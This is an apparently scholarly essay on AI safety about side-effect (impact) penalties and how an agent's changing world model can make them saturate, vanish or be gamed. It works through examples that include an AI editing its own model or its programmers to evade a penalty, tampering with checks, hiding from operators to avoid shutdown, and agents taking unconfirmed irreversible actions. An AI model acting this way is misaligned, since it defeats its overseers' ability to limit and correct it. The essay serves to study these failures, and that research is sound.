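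The example also assumes a crude penalty that counts the variables an action affects. A nudged atom and a burnt-down house each count as one, so the count reaches its maximum once the agent learns that everything is connected. A penalty based on the size of each effect would give the distant atoms almost no weight. Yudkowsky acknowledges that counting is not the only option.

The agent might also learn the new physics while its options are still limited, in which case testers could discover the flat penalty with little harm done. Yudkowsky says only that the threshold could "possibly" come after the AI is too intelligent to shut down. Engineers could also inspect the penalty directly. After each update, they could have the agent score a plan they know is careful and one they know is reckless. Equal scores would reveal the problem, provided the agent had not tampered with them. *Context disaster*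 is mainly about judging an AI by its outward behaviour, and it allows that some of its arguments may not apply to internal measurements like these.

Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends this style of argument by saying that if even one of the predicted cases is real, developers can't rely on observation alone. That is a good reason to look for failures that appear late, but it doesn't make this particular failure likely.

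Naiff and Goel instead suggest that developers train the world model first and then, without altering it, train a separate classifier on human ratings of impact. The classifier would learn what counts as impact in terms of the agent's mature concepts, so the protection would last only as long as those concepts stayed the same.

### A distance for every model

Yudkowsky also considers a penalty that would apply to any model the agent might adopt. For every allowed model M, and any two outcomes o and o′ in that model, there would be a distance ‖o − o′‖. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing and π any other policy. The penalty for π is then proportional to

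E‖(o|π₀) − (o|π)‖,

the expected distance between what happens under the two policies. In a model with atoms, the distance would reflect how far they moved. In a model with quarks or quantum fields, it would give roughly the same answer for the same events. It would also work in cruder models, such as one that deals only in chess moves, so that developers could watch the penalty operating early on.

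He doesn't supply such a distance, and he says the requirement already sounds far from trivial. The standard rules for distances don't help much. They require that the distance between two outcomes is zero only if the outcomes are identical, that it is the same in both directions, and that going through a third outcome is never shorter. A distance of 1 between any two different outcomes obeys all three rules, but it saturates immediately. Multiplying every distance by 36 doesn't break the rules either. Designers would still have to specify which changes matter, and on what scale, in models they have never seen. De Blanc's translation maps address much the same problem.

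Even an accurate measure of movement could be a poor measure of harm. Naiff and Goel discuss an example of Armstrong's, in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. The Earth contains roughly three trillion times as many atoms as all living people put together, so shifting the planet by far less than the width of an atom scores the same as moving everybody by a metre. This problem arises only if the AI can predict orbits that far ahead.

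Impact penalties can also fail when the AI's model stays the same. An AI penalized for moving the world away from a baseline might cure cancer and then kill people to bring the death rate back up. The designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but if the AI paints cars with self-replicating pink machines, the spread of those machines would be exempt too. They also can't just forbid the AI to cancel its own effects, because some effects should be cancelled. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. These cases differ in whether people want the effect, which can't be determined from a measure of its size.

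The penalty could also reward the AI for holding the world still. Yudkowsky imagines the AI editing its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done if it had stayed idle. Given several tasks in a row, it might use the first to build a weather-control system so that its later actions wouldn't disturb the weather. In 2012 he raised a similar objection to Armstrong's post, predicting that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its accidental effects.

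Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a limited objective makes such projects not worth pursuing. If the task can earn at most 1 point and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. The penalty therefore only has to exceed 1 for massive nanotechnology while leaving some modest plan worthwhile. This answers the objection if the penalty still works, but a penalty stuck at zero would not deter the nanotechnology.

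Chaotic systems such as the weather magnify small disturbances, so almost anything the agent does will eventually change the position of every air molecule. Under the atom formula, those molecules add about the same amount to the penalty whatever the agent does, so steering a hurricane towards a city would add little extra.

Lindner and colleagues use the same fact to show how a penalty can make the agent do nothing. They consider penalties that compare the agent's future with one specific future in which it does nothing. In a chaotic world the two always differ greatly, so the agent does nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ allows harmful effects as well as harmless ones. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting detailed consequences. Limiting its predictions would not be a good solution, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

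### Counting only foreseeable effects

One way to deal with chaos is to ignore effects that the agent couldn't have predicted. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because breakfast included apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The result matters a great deal, but Armstrong and Levinstein would not call the breakfast high-impact, since many minor events could have swung the vote.

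Armstrong's 2012 post explains how to calculate such a penalty. The AI estimates how likely each kind of future is if it acts and if it doesn't, then subtracts one set of probabilities from the other. Suppose its action will move a hurricane from one unknown place to another. The chance of a hurricane in any given place hardly changes, so the penalty is close to zero. If the AI instead estimated the difference between the two futures directly, it would know that some place would get a hurricane because of its action, and the penalty would be large. Lindner and colleagues considered comparing probabilities promising, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete penalty that did so.

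In the comments, Christiano defended the idea with a simplified example in which a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million small events happen. Changing any one event changes whether the hurricane occurs. But if even one of the other events is a coin toss, the chance of a hurricane stays at 50%, so the penalty is zero.

The size of the penalty therefore depends on how well the agent can predict the other events. In a smaller version with ten other independent events, each of which the agent predicts correctly with probability q, changing one event alters the chance of a hurricane by (2q − 1)¹⁰. At 60% accuracy this is about one in ten million, at 90% it is 11%, and at 99% it is 82%. The action and its consequences are the same in all three cases. Better prediction can change the penalty without an ontology shift, but if an agent adopts a new physics because that physics gives better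 predictions, its penalties will change for this reason as well.

Yudkowsky worries that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the agent's knowledge with the world. He asks whether an AI could release environmental poisons as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. The answer depends on how the penalty combines the changes in each person's risk. Suppose a poison will kill exactly one person in a town of 1,000, and nobody can tell whom. Each resident's risk of death rises by 0.001. If the penalty is the largest change in any one person's risk, it is 0.001, compared with 1 for a known victim. If the penalty is the sum of the changes, it is 1 in both cases. A penalty based on a list of features chosen by people would also count the death if the list included total deaths. Under any of these rules, an agent that doesn't foresee any death incurs no penalty.

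People would welcome some foreseeable effects. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an AI that answers a mathematical question and foresees that the answer will lead to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer might reveal even more, so the AI takes drastic action to cancel the effect. Christiano proposed counting only effects outside a sealed box during the next hour, and destroying everything in the box except the answer before the hour is up. He described this as a formal version of "stay in the box" and doubted that anyone could extend it to more useful work.

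A penalty based on the agent's beliefs also gives the agent a reason to change those beliefs. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that modifies the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They note the argument that an AI committed to low impact would keep its future versions equally careful, but they don't find it fully reassuring. If the designers had defined the probabilities as, in effect, the output of a particular box, the AI could alter the box and its output would still count as the probabilities.

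## Penalties on a list of features chosen by people

A penalty on moved atoms depends on physics that the agent may later revise. People usually describe the world in coarser terms, such as share prices, which still apply after an agent learns about quarks. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a penalty based on such descriptions and called it "twenty billion questions". Designers would list millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would estimate how these turn out with and without it, and incur a penalty for the difference.

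### From a list to a number

The listed quantities needn't matter to anyone, as long as it is hard for the AI to gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become harder to find as the list grows, because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every quantity as it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control. Designers must also leave out anything that the AI's presence alone changes. For example, they can't list the AI's own electricity use, but they can list the whole county's if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

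Possible worlds that agree on every listed quantity fall into the same cell and count as the same. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that a real possibility, the start signal could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal arrives and ¬X that the gas blocks it, the penalty is

R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|,

where the maximum is over all cells.

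This formula works badly for long lists. Suppose the list has ten quantities, each equally likely to be high or low without the AI. That makes 1,024 cells, each with a probability of about 0.001. If the AI forces one quantity to be high, half the cells double in probability and the rest become impossible, so the largest change is only about 0.001. Forcing nine raises it to about 0.5, and forcing all ten raises it to 0.999. The penalty stays near zero until the AI controls most of the quantities. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum. For example, half the sum of the changes over all cells reaches 0.5 as soon as the AI fixes one quantity.

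Naiff and Goel write the idea differently, by comparing the features themselves. Let φᵢ(s) be the value of feature *i* in situation *s*, and let Φ(s) be the whole list of values. With s₁ as the situation after the action and s₀ as the baseline situation, the impact is

I(a) = E‖Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)‖∞ = E maxᵢ |φᵢ(s₁) − φᵢ(s₀)|.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ is the max-norm, which keeps only the largest difference on the list, and E averages over the agent's predictions.

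Suppose an AI has to make paperclips. It can use its own workshop, with a task value of 9, or take over a region's steelworks, with a task value of 10. The differences below are invented, and each is in units of that feature's ordinary daily variation.

| Feature | Use the workshop | Take over the steelworks |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure in Dhaka | 0 | 0.1 |
| Brightness at the South Pole | 0 | 0 |
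| Shanghai closing figure | 0.1 | 6 |
| Largest difference | 0.1 | 6 |
| Net score at λ = 1 | 8.9 | 4 |

The AI uses the workshop. If the Shanghai figure weren't on the list, the scores would be 9 and 9.9, and the AI would take over the steelworks.

### Orbits, fans and units

The max-norm compares unlike things, so the result depends on the units. In Armstrong's example, an AI disturbs the planets' orbits. Suppose it eventually displaces the Earth by a million kilometres, while another plan kills all eight billion people. The first plan has the larger impact if we measure in kilometres and billions of deaths (1,000,000 against 8), but the smaller impact if we measure shares of the Earth's distance from the Sun and of the population (about 0.007 against 1).

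Naiff and Goel use the example to argue that large natural objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, would not supply the right features by themselves. They conclude that designers have to specify what people care about. The list is therefore less independent of human values than it first appeared, because even a list of things nobody values needs a scale on which mass death counts as large.

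The size of a penalty can depend heavily on how a single object is described, as with the spinning fan that Amodei and colleagues mention. If a fan turns 20 times a second and a robot briefly disturbs its power supply, delaying it by a fortieth of a second, the blades end up half a turn from where they would have been. That is the largest possible difference in angle, so a penalty based on the blades' angle is at least as large for this harmless delay as for switching the fan off. A penalty based on speed is almost zero for the delay once the fan has recovered, but still counts switching the fan off in full. If an agent starts to model the blades in order to predict airflow, its feature for the fan could change from speed to angle without anyone editing the list.

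### When listed features change

Armstrong and Levinstein have a partial answer to the loss of concepts. The features don't need exact meanings, so "the Shanghai closing figure" can be defined as the signal on a particular wire. If there were no stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the AI could still compare the signal with and without its own activity. The ends of de Blanc's corridor kept their identity in a similar way, because the agent's sensor identified them.

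The wire can still stop being useful. If the exchange moves its data to another cable, the old wire is blank whatever the AI does, so the feature adds nothing to the penalty. A long list gives some protection against this. If taking over the steelworks also moves the price of steel by 5 units, and that price is on the list, the penalty only falls from 6 to 5 and the AI still uses the workshop.

A long list gives no such protection against features that start to vary with every action. Suppose the AI's weather model improves until it predicts that every action will change later weather around the world, and a billion features now differ from the baseline by independent, normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of one unit. The largest of a billion such differences is typically about 6. The workshop then has a penalty of about 6 and the steelworks only slightly more, so the penalty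 has saturated and the AI takes over the steelworks. Adding up the sizes of the differences instead would give both plans a penalty of around 800 million, and the AI would do nothing.

Lindner and colleagues had warned that using coarse features doesn't remove this sensitivity, because small disturbances can grow until they change the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein thought the AI's limited foresight would help, because the AI's probabilities would leave out accidental effects but still reflect larger, deliberate ones. This helps less as the AI gets better at predicting.

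They also worried about the processing that prepares inputs for the AI's probability estimates. If designers define the penalty carelessly, a change to that processing could change what the penalty means. Such a change could affect every feature on the list at once, so adding more features wouldn't help.

### Effects that no feature registers

An agent can also learn something new that leaves every listed feature clear and correctly estimated. For instance, a better understanding of biology or persuasion could give it ways to harm people without changing any listed feature.

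*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such omissions. In the model, people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the agent's objective rewards only some of them. The paper proves that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for something it is rewarded for. Holding the missing attributes constant solves the problem, which supports the idea of impact penalties. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that these attributes are presumably numerous and unknown.

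The same argument applies to an incomplete penalty list, since the agent can still use as a resource any attribute that is in neither the objective nor the list. One of their examples is a content recommender with four equally valued attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The agent's reward is the sum of ad revenue and engagement. The starting values here are invented.

| Attributes held constant | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
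|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Diversity and well-being | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5 | 7 | 19.2 |

Adding diversity to the list recovers most of the loss, but people are still worse off than at the start, and well-being is gone. An agent that knew no way to trade well-being for revenue would have left it alone, so its omission from the list might go unnoticed until the agent's model improved. Even a complete list may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people can still have a catastrophic objective.

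*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) measures the effect of a missing channel in software agents. It sorts the calls that AI agents make to software tools into five classes, by how far their results can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their system would have asked for human approval before all 29 actions. When they treated fetching a web page as ordinary reading rather than a possible way to leak data, it would have asked before only 18.

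A new channel doesn't change what the task objective means, but it gives the agent more ways to score well on a misspecified objective, and the penalty doesn't measure the resulting harm. A lost or re-estimated feature can also damage the objective, if the objective uses that feature. If a trading AI's profits and its penalty both depend on the Shanghai wire, a blank wire spoils both. Most objectives use few features, so a change to one item on a list of billions usually won't affect the objective. Changes to shared processing are more likely to affect both the objective and the penalty.

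### An agent that edits its own model

Naiff and Goel want an agent's judgements of impact to stay close to human ones as its world model improves. They note that people's judgements can shift too. For example, a believer who loses faith may stop seeing private blasphemy as a serious act.

They also describe an incentive for the agent to alter its model so that it "believes" its impact is low. They think this incentive is stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because changing the model also helps the agent reach goals in the real world. An agent that fakes its reward makes no paperclips, but one that removes share prices from its forecasts can take over the steelworks, make the paperclips and avoid the penalty.

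The agent would have to edit its model selectively, since it would plan badly if it also corrupted its forecasts of steel supplies. The agent gains from the edit only if it will calculate the penalty later, with the altered model. If it instead uses its present model to judge the plan "edit the model, then take over the steelworks", it predicts the change in share prices and the penalty applies.

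To study these problems, Naiff and Goel propose testing existing penalties in a setting where the agent never sees the true state of the world and predicts its next observations with an imperfect model. Researchers would then refine the model and examine how this affects each penalty, using formal analysis and simple simulated worlds. They also propose studying whether an agent can learn a measure of impact from biased people who disagree, and whether a capable agent could circumvent it.

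### Whether impact is easier to learn than value

Instead of writing a list, designers could have the agent learn what people regard as a large impact. A complete account of human values would already cover side effects, but Naiff and Goel give several reasons impact alone may be easier to learn.

A learned measure has to be accurate only for low-impact actions. It doesn't matter whether a disaster scores 50 or 5,000, as long as the score steers the agent back towards safer actions. An ontology shift makes this condition harder to meet, because the agent may discover options unlike anything in the training data, and the measure may give a disastrous one a low score. An agent that seeks high task value at a low penalty will tend to find such mistakes. The measure's high scores can therefore still be rough, but it has to avoid false low scores in every situation the agent can reach.

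Naiff and Goel also argue that a measure of impact can safely err towards caution, though the agent will perform somewhat worse. Designers can build in this caution for unfamiliar cases. Waghmare and Sufi's system, for example, puts any tool call it doesn't recognise into the most severe class. After an ontology shift, though, almost everything may be unfamiliar, and the agent would stop. Caution can reduce performance even with familiar tools. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refuses any call that changes data unless a hand-written account of the tools contains a good enough way to undo it. Average task reward rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task area. For one model handling retail requests, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

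Learned caution may err in the unsafe direction. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained a small language model to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. On the office tools used in training, unconfirmed actions fell from 94 in 498 tasks to none. In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, two trained versions made 24 and 37 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the original model. Both also completed more of the shop tasks than the original, so their skill carried over better than their caution. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of tools instead of their effects. When they wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the names in training, the count fell only from 24 to 19. The experiment tested a change of surroundings,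 not an ontology shift, but the objective still worked while the safeguard weakened.

Another argument is that an impact penalty can use rough stand-ins for what people care about. People would count the disappearance of the moon as a huge impact even if they cared only about its consequences. Naiff and Goel require that a large change in the stand-in imply a large change in something people care about. This prevents false alarms, but a safeguard needs the reverse condition, that harm to people changes some stand-in. A pandemic, for example, would harm people without changing the moon. An ontology shift is unlikely to make "the moon" meaningless, but the agent can learn from it how to do harm without changing any stand-in.

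People may also agree more about impact than about value. Naiff and Goel note that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Their blasphemy example suggests that this agreement has limits, since a believer and an unbeliever rate the same act differently because they disagree about what exists. When people disagree, the agent could use the highest rating anyone gives. This keeps the agent cautious, but with enough people, nearly every act will be serious to somebody, and the penalty will be near its maximum almost regardless of what the agent does.

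### A separate impact classifier

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an agent could learn its impact penalty over many tasks, with parameters separate from those for the task. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. Naiff and Goel also keep impact separate from the task, using a classifier that developers would train on human ratings once the world model is finished.

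Their precedent is a classifier that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. The researchers treated as injurious every example that human labellers marked "Unsure", and set a very strict threshold. The final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages in an ordinary test set and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, with almost no loss of quality in the stories. Rejecting harmless passages did little harm because the story generator could try again, whereas an agent may have only one useful plan. People deliberately looking for failures still found them, but the average time they needed with the help of a tool rose from 13 minutes before the adversarial training to 26 minutes after it.

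That filter reads finished text, so retraining the generator wouldn't change what the filter's inputs mean. But if a classifier reads a world model's internal numbers, retraining the model could change what those numbers mean. Suppose one number tracks breakage, another tracks distance travelled, and the classifier uses only the first. A careful plan has values of 0 and 6, and a reckless one has 6 and 1, so their penalties are 0 and 6. Retraining could swap the two numbers without making the model's predictions any worse, because the rest of the network would adapt. Without an update, the classifier would then give the careful plan a penalty of 6 and the reckless one a penalty of 1. With task values of 9 for the careful plan and 10 for the reckless one, and λ at 1, the agent would choose the reckless plan.

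If ordinary code calculates the task score, say by counting finished paperclips, this retraining damages only the safeguard. If the score comes from another classifier reading the same internal numbers, the score and the safeguard can fail together. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that caution a model has learned as part of its own behaviour may survive a second round of training aimed at helpfulness. Such caution is part of the model that developers retrain, unlike a separate classifier, which stays unchanged.

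Developers could collect new ratings after every update, but this would take repeated human work, and the old classifier would be unreliable in the meantime. They could also keep a copy of the old world model just for the classifier. Changes in the agent's concepts would then not alter the classifier's inputs, but the classifier would miss any effect the old model couldn't predict.

In several systems from 2026, people rate tools or actions themselves, so the ratings don't depend on the agent's world model and don't change when the agent is retrained. These ratings are much like a short version of Armstrong and Levinstein's list. *CASEL* (2026) gives each tool a fixed severity score, based on details such as its access to sensitive data, and adjusts the score for the scale of the action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by whether they are reversible, whether they reach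 other people and whether they give anyone new access.

The ratings can still be wrong. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of Waghmare and Sufi's classifications, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the original list, and 67 of the others were more severe than the originals. The researchers also tested a command that saves changes to a software project, which their list rated as fully reversible. If the project was in the middle of combining two versions, the documented way to undo the command didn't restore everything.

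## Penalties on lost abilities: reachable states and attainable goals

Designers who use a list or a classifier have to decide which features matter, but they can avoid that choice by penalising lost abilities instead. Krakovna and colleagues measure which states of the world an agent can still reach after an action, while Turner and colleagues measure how well it could still pursue other goals. The two penalties are closely related, but they can respond very differently when the agent's model gains new distinctions.

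### Counting reachable states

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. When γ is 1, speed doesn't matter, and R is the agent's best chance of ever getting from x to y. The penalty, called relative reachability, is

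d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Here s is the situation after the action, and s′ is the situation after the null action. The sum covers every state y in the model, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the average loss of reachability, and gains for some states don't offset losses for others.

Unlike the simpler measure, which penalizes one broken vase as much as a hundred, the relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but it soon levels off. In a room of intact vases that nobody can repair, each vase the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing. Because the penalty is calculated by counting states, it also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

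### A vase and some specks of dust

Suppose the household robot can fetch the cup by going round the vase, for a task value of 2.0, or by going through it, for 2.1. Its model has two states, "vase intact" and "vase broken", and λ is 1. Going round keeps both states reachable, so the penalty is 0. Breaking the vase makes one of the two unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. The net score is 2.0 for going round and 1.6 for going through, so the robot goes round.

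The robot then learns a finer model that also tracks n specks of dust on the floor. When it crosses the room by either route, each speck ends up to the left or right of its track and stays there for good. By choosing exactly where to roll, the robot can produce any combination, so at the start it can reach all 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations of vase and dust. (This leaves out the undisturbed starting arrangement, which would change the figures only slightly.) Once the robot has gone round the vase, two combinations remain, because it could still break the vase later. If it has gone through, one remains. The penalties are therefore

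1 − 1/2ⁿ for going round and 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for going through.

| Specks tracked | Penalty: round / through | Net score: round / through | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.6 | Goes round |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.75 | 1.5 / 1.35 | Goes round |
| 2 | 0.75 / 0.875 | 1.25 / 1.225 | Goes round |
| 3 | 0.875 / 0.938 | 1.125 / 1.163 | Breaks the vase |
| 10 | 0.9990 / 0.9995 | 1.001 / 1.1005 | Breaks the vase |

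With three specks of dust, the robot starts breaking the vase, even though nobody cares about the dust and the task values haven't changed. The penalty has saturated because both routes put almost every state out of reach. At n = 3, raising λ to any value between 1.6 and about 2.29 makes the robot go round the vase again. From n = 4 onwards, no value works, because a λ high enough to protect the vase makes standing still the best option.

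A different refinement pushes the penalty towards zero. Suppose the new model leaves out dust but distinguishes m arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can turn any arrangement into any other. There are now m + 1 states, and breaking the vase makes only the intact state unreachable, so the penalty is 1/(m + 1). At m = 10 that is about 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 the robot gains by taking the short route, so it breaks the vase.

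Designers could fix the second case by weighting states unequally, which the general family of penalties described by Krakovna and colleagues allows. If "intact" keeps half the weight and the arrangements of pieces share the other half, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 again. This doesn't help with the dust, which divides "intact" and "broken" into equally many states, so sharing out the old weights still gives every state equal weight. The penalty would have to measure whether the robot can still achieve the goal of an intact vase, wherever the dust ends up.

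### Measuring attainable goals

Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation. Designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that the agent doesn't pursue. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state s and then devoted itself to that reward. With ∅ as the null action, the penalty is

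P(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward. The division expresses the penalty as a share of everything the agent could attain by waiting. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that hides from its operators to avoid a shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and designers want to discourage that too.

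Krakovna and colleagues note that attainable utility generalises their reachability measure. If each state has its own auxiliary reward, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can't visit that state twice, then the attainable value of each reward equals the reachability of its state. A model with more states therefore implies a different set of goals.

Designers can keep the same goals when the model changes. Suppose the robot's two auxiliary goals are "vase intact" and "vase broken", and each keeps its meaning in the new model regardless of the state of the dust or the pieces. A patient robot that goes round the vase can still attain both goals, so it gets no penalty. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer attain "vase intact", and its scaled penalty is 0.5. These penalties are the same for any n or m, so the robot always goes round.

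In their simulations, however, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Doing this again for a refined model would produce new goals. Suppose the robot is so patient that only its final state matters. It heads for the best state it can reach, and if it can reach k states, the best one has an average reward of k/(k + 1). With three specks of dust, the robot can attain an average of 16/17 by waiting, 2/3 after going round and 1/2 after breaking the vase. Averaged over many random goals, the scaled penalties are 0.29 for going round and 0.47 for breaking the vase. The table compares the options, with λ still at 1.

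| New distinctions | Relative reachability: round / through | Redrawn random goals: round / through | Old goals carried over: round / through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 specks of dust | 0.875 / 0.938, breaks the vase | 0.29 / 0.47, goes round | 0 / 0.5, goes round |
| 3 arrangements of pieces | 0 / 0.25, goes round | 0 / 0.06, breaks the vase | 0 / 0.5, goes round |
| 10 arrangements of pieces | 0 / 0.09, breaks the vase | 0 / 0.01, breaks the vase | 0 / 0.5, goes round |

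Random goals work well for the dust, but they work worse than relative reachability for the pieces. If a vase can break in many ways, one of the broken states probably has a reward close to the best available, so breaking the vase barely reduces the reward the robot can attain. Attainable utility is therefore reliable here only if the goals carry over to the robot's new concepts.

### When the penalty provably stays the same

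The result with carried-over goals holds more generally. Reinforcement learning already has a theorem about models that describe the same world in more or less detail. In *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022) state the original version, which they credit to Ravindran and Barto, and extend it to continuous states and actions. They simplify a problem to make learning more efficient, but the theorem applies equally when an agent's model becomes more detailed.

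Let f assign an old state to each new state, and let g assign an old action to each new action. (The choice of g can depend on the state.) Every old state and action must have at least one new counterpart. A bar marks quantities in the old model, and T(s″ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s″ after action *a*. The map is exact if two conditions hold for every new state and action:

1. Rewards match: R(s, a) = R̄(f(s), g(a)).
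2. Transitions match: for every old state z, T̄(z | f(s), g(a)) is the sum of T(s″ | s, a) over all new states s″ that f assigns to z.

The dust example meets both conditions. The map f leaves out the dust, and g maps every exact path round the vase to the old action "go round".

The theorem states that the best attainable totals are then equal: Q(s, a) = Q̄(f(s), g(a)). For a finite model, we can prove this by induction on the number of steps the agent plans ahead. With no steps left, every total is zero in both models. Now suppose the totals match for k steps. The best total from a new state s is the maximum over its actions. Since g covers every old action, this equals the best total from f(s) in the old model. The total for k + 1 steps is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected best total from the next state. The immediate rewards match by condition 1. To compare the expectations,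 we group the possible next states by the old state that f assigns to them. All the states in a group have the same best total, and by condition 2 the group has the same probability as its old state. The expectations therefore match, and so do the totals for k + 1 steps. If γ is below 1, these totals approach the totals for an unlimited future as k grows, so those match as well.

To apply the theorem to attainable utility, suppose the map is exact for every auxiliary reward and sends the new null action to the old one. Then

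P(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q̄ᵢ(f(s), g(a)) − Q̄ᵢ(f(s), ∅)| = P̄(f(s), g(a)).

The penalty for each action and the sum that scales it are unchanged. If the map also preserves the task reward, the penalised reward is the same in both models. Applying the theorem to the penalised reward then shows that the agent ranks its plans as it did before. Designers therefore preserve both the objective and the penalty as long as they carry them over in the same way. A misspecified objective stays misspecified, but the penalty limits its effects as well as it did before.

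Turner and colleagues had proved that if designers scale the penalty by the impact of some mild action, multiplying every auxiliary reward by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change the agent's behavior. This result is narrower because it covers a change in the units of the goals but not a change in the states.

The equality also holds only for the best attainable totals. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that an exact map need not preserve the value of an arbitrary way of behaving. Real agents learn estimates of their auxiliary values, and a half-trained robot might protect the vase well when the dust is to its left but badly when the dust is to its right. The old model can't represent that difference, so the robot's estimated penalty can depend on the dust even though the true penalty doesn't.

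### Changes the proof does not cover

Many changes of model, such as the one in De Blanc's corridor, have no exact map. If the new middle cell corresponds to old cell 2, a step left from it should lead to the left end, but it leads to new cell 2. If it corresponds to old cell 3, a step right should lead to the right end, but it leads to new cell 4.

Nearly exact maps still give some protection. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues show that when rewards and transitions match approximately, the best attainable totals do too. If none of the auxiliary totals changes by more than ε, each difference in the penalty changes by at most 2ε, and so does their average. The robot's choice stays the same if one action was ahead by a wide enough margin, but in the vase example the margins can be small.

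A change in the penalty is sometimes a correction. Suppose the robot learns that its wheels shake the floor enough to topple the vase. Its transitions no longer match those in the old model because the old model was wrong, so the penalty for driving past the vase should go up.

New actions are harder to handle, because g has to assign each of them an old action with the same effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is "vase intact", with a reward of 1 for each step at which the vase is whole. Before the robot knows about glue, it loses nearly all the reward it could attain if it breaks the vase, so the scaled penalty is close to 1. Then it learns to repair a vase in ten steps. If the glued vase counts as intact, the robot loses only the reward for those ten steps, and with a discount factor of 0.996 the penalty falls to about 0.04. A penalty that small may be right for a flowerpot but wrong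 for an antique. The auxiliary goal doesn't distinguish the two, because the distinction made no difference when the model included no way to repair anything.

The map can also be exact for some rewards and not for others. When the earlier robot's concept "cup" was replaced by shapes and materials, its objective had no exact counterpart. An auxiliary goal such as "stand in the far corner" could have been translated exactly, but it would not have protected the vase, because breaking the vase would not affect it. A goal that needed the vase intact would have protected it, but would also have relied on the concept "vase", which was being replaced too. The auxiliary goals most useful for protecting an object may therefore be the most vulnerable when the agent's description of that object changes.

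### Turner's case that impact does not depend on ontology

Alexander Turner, lead author of the attainable-utility papers, hoped for more than a penalty that is preserved under exact maps. In 2018 he listed requirements for impact measures. One was that a measure should be representation-agnostic, so that an agent that describes the world differently but acts the same way calculates roughly the same impact. Another was that a measure shouldn't rely on the agent having learned human values, to avoid "shared points of failure". He later withdrew his support for this way of grading measures.

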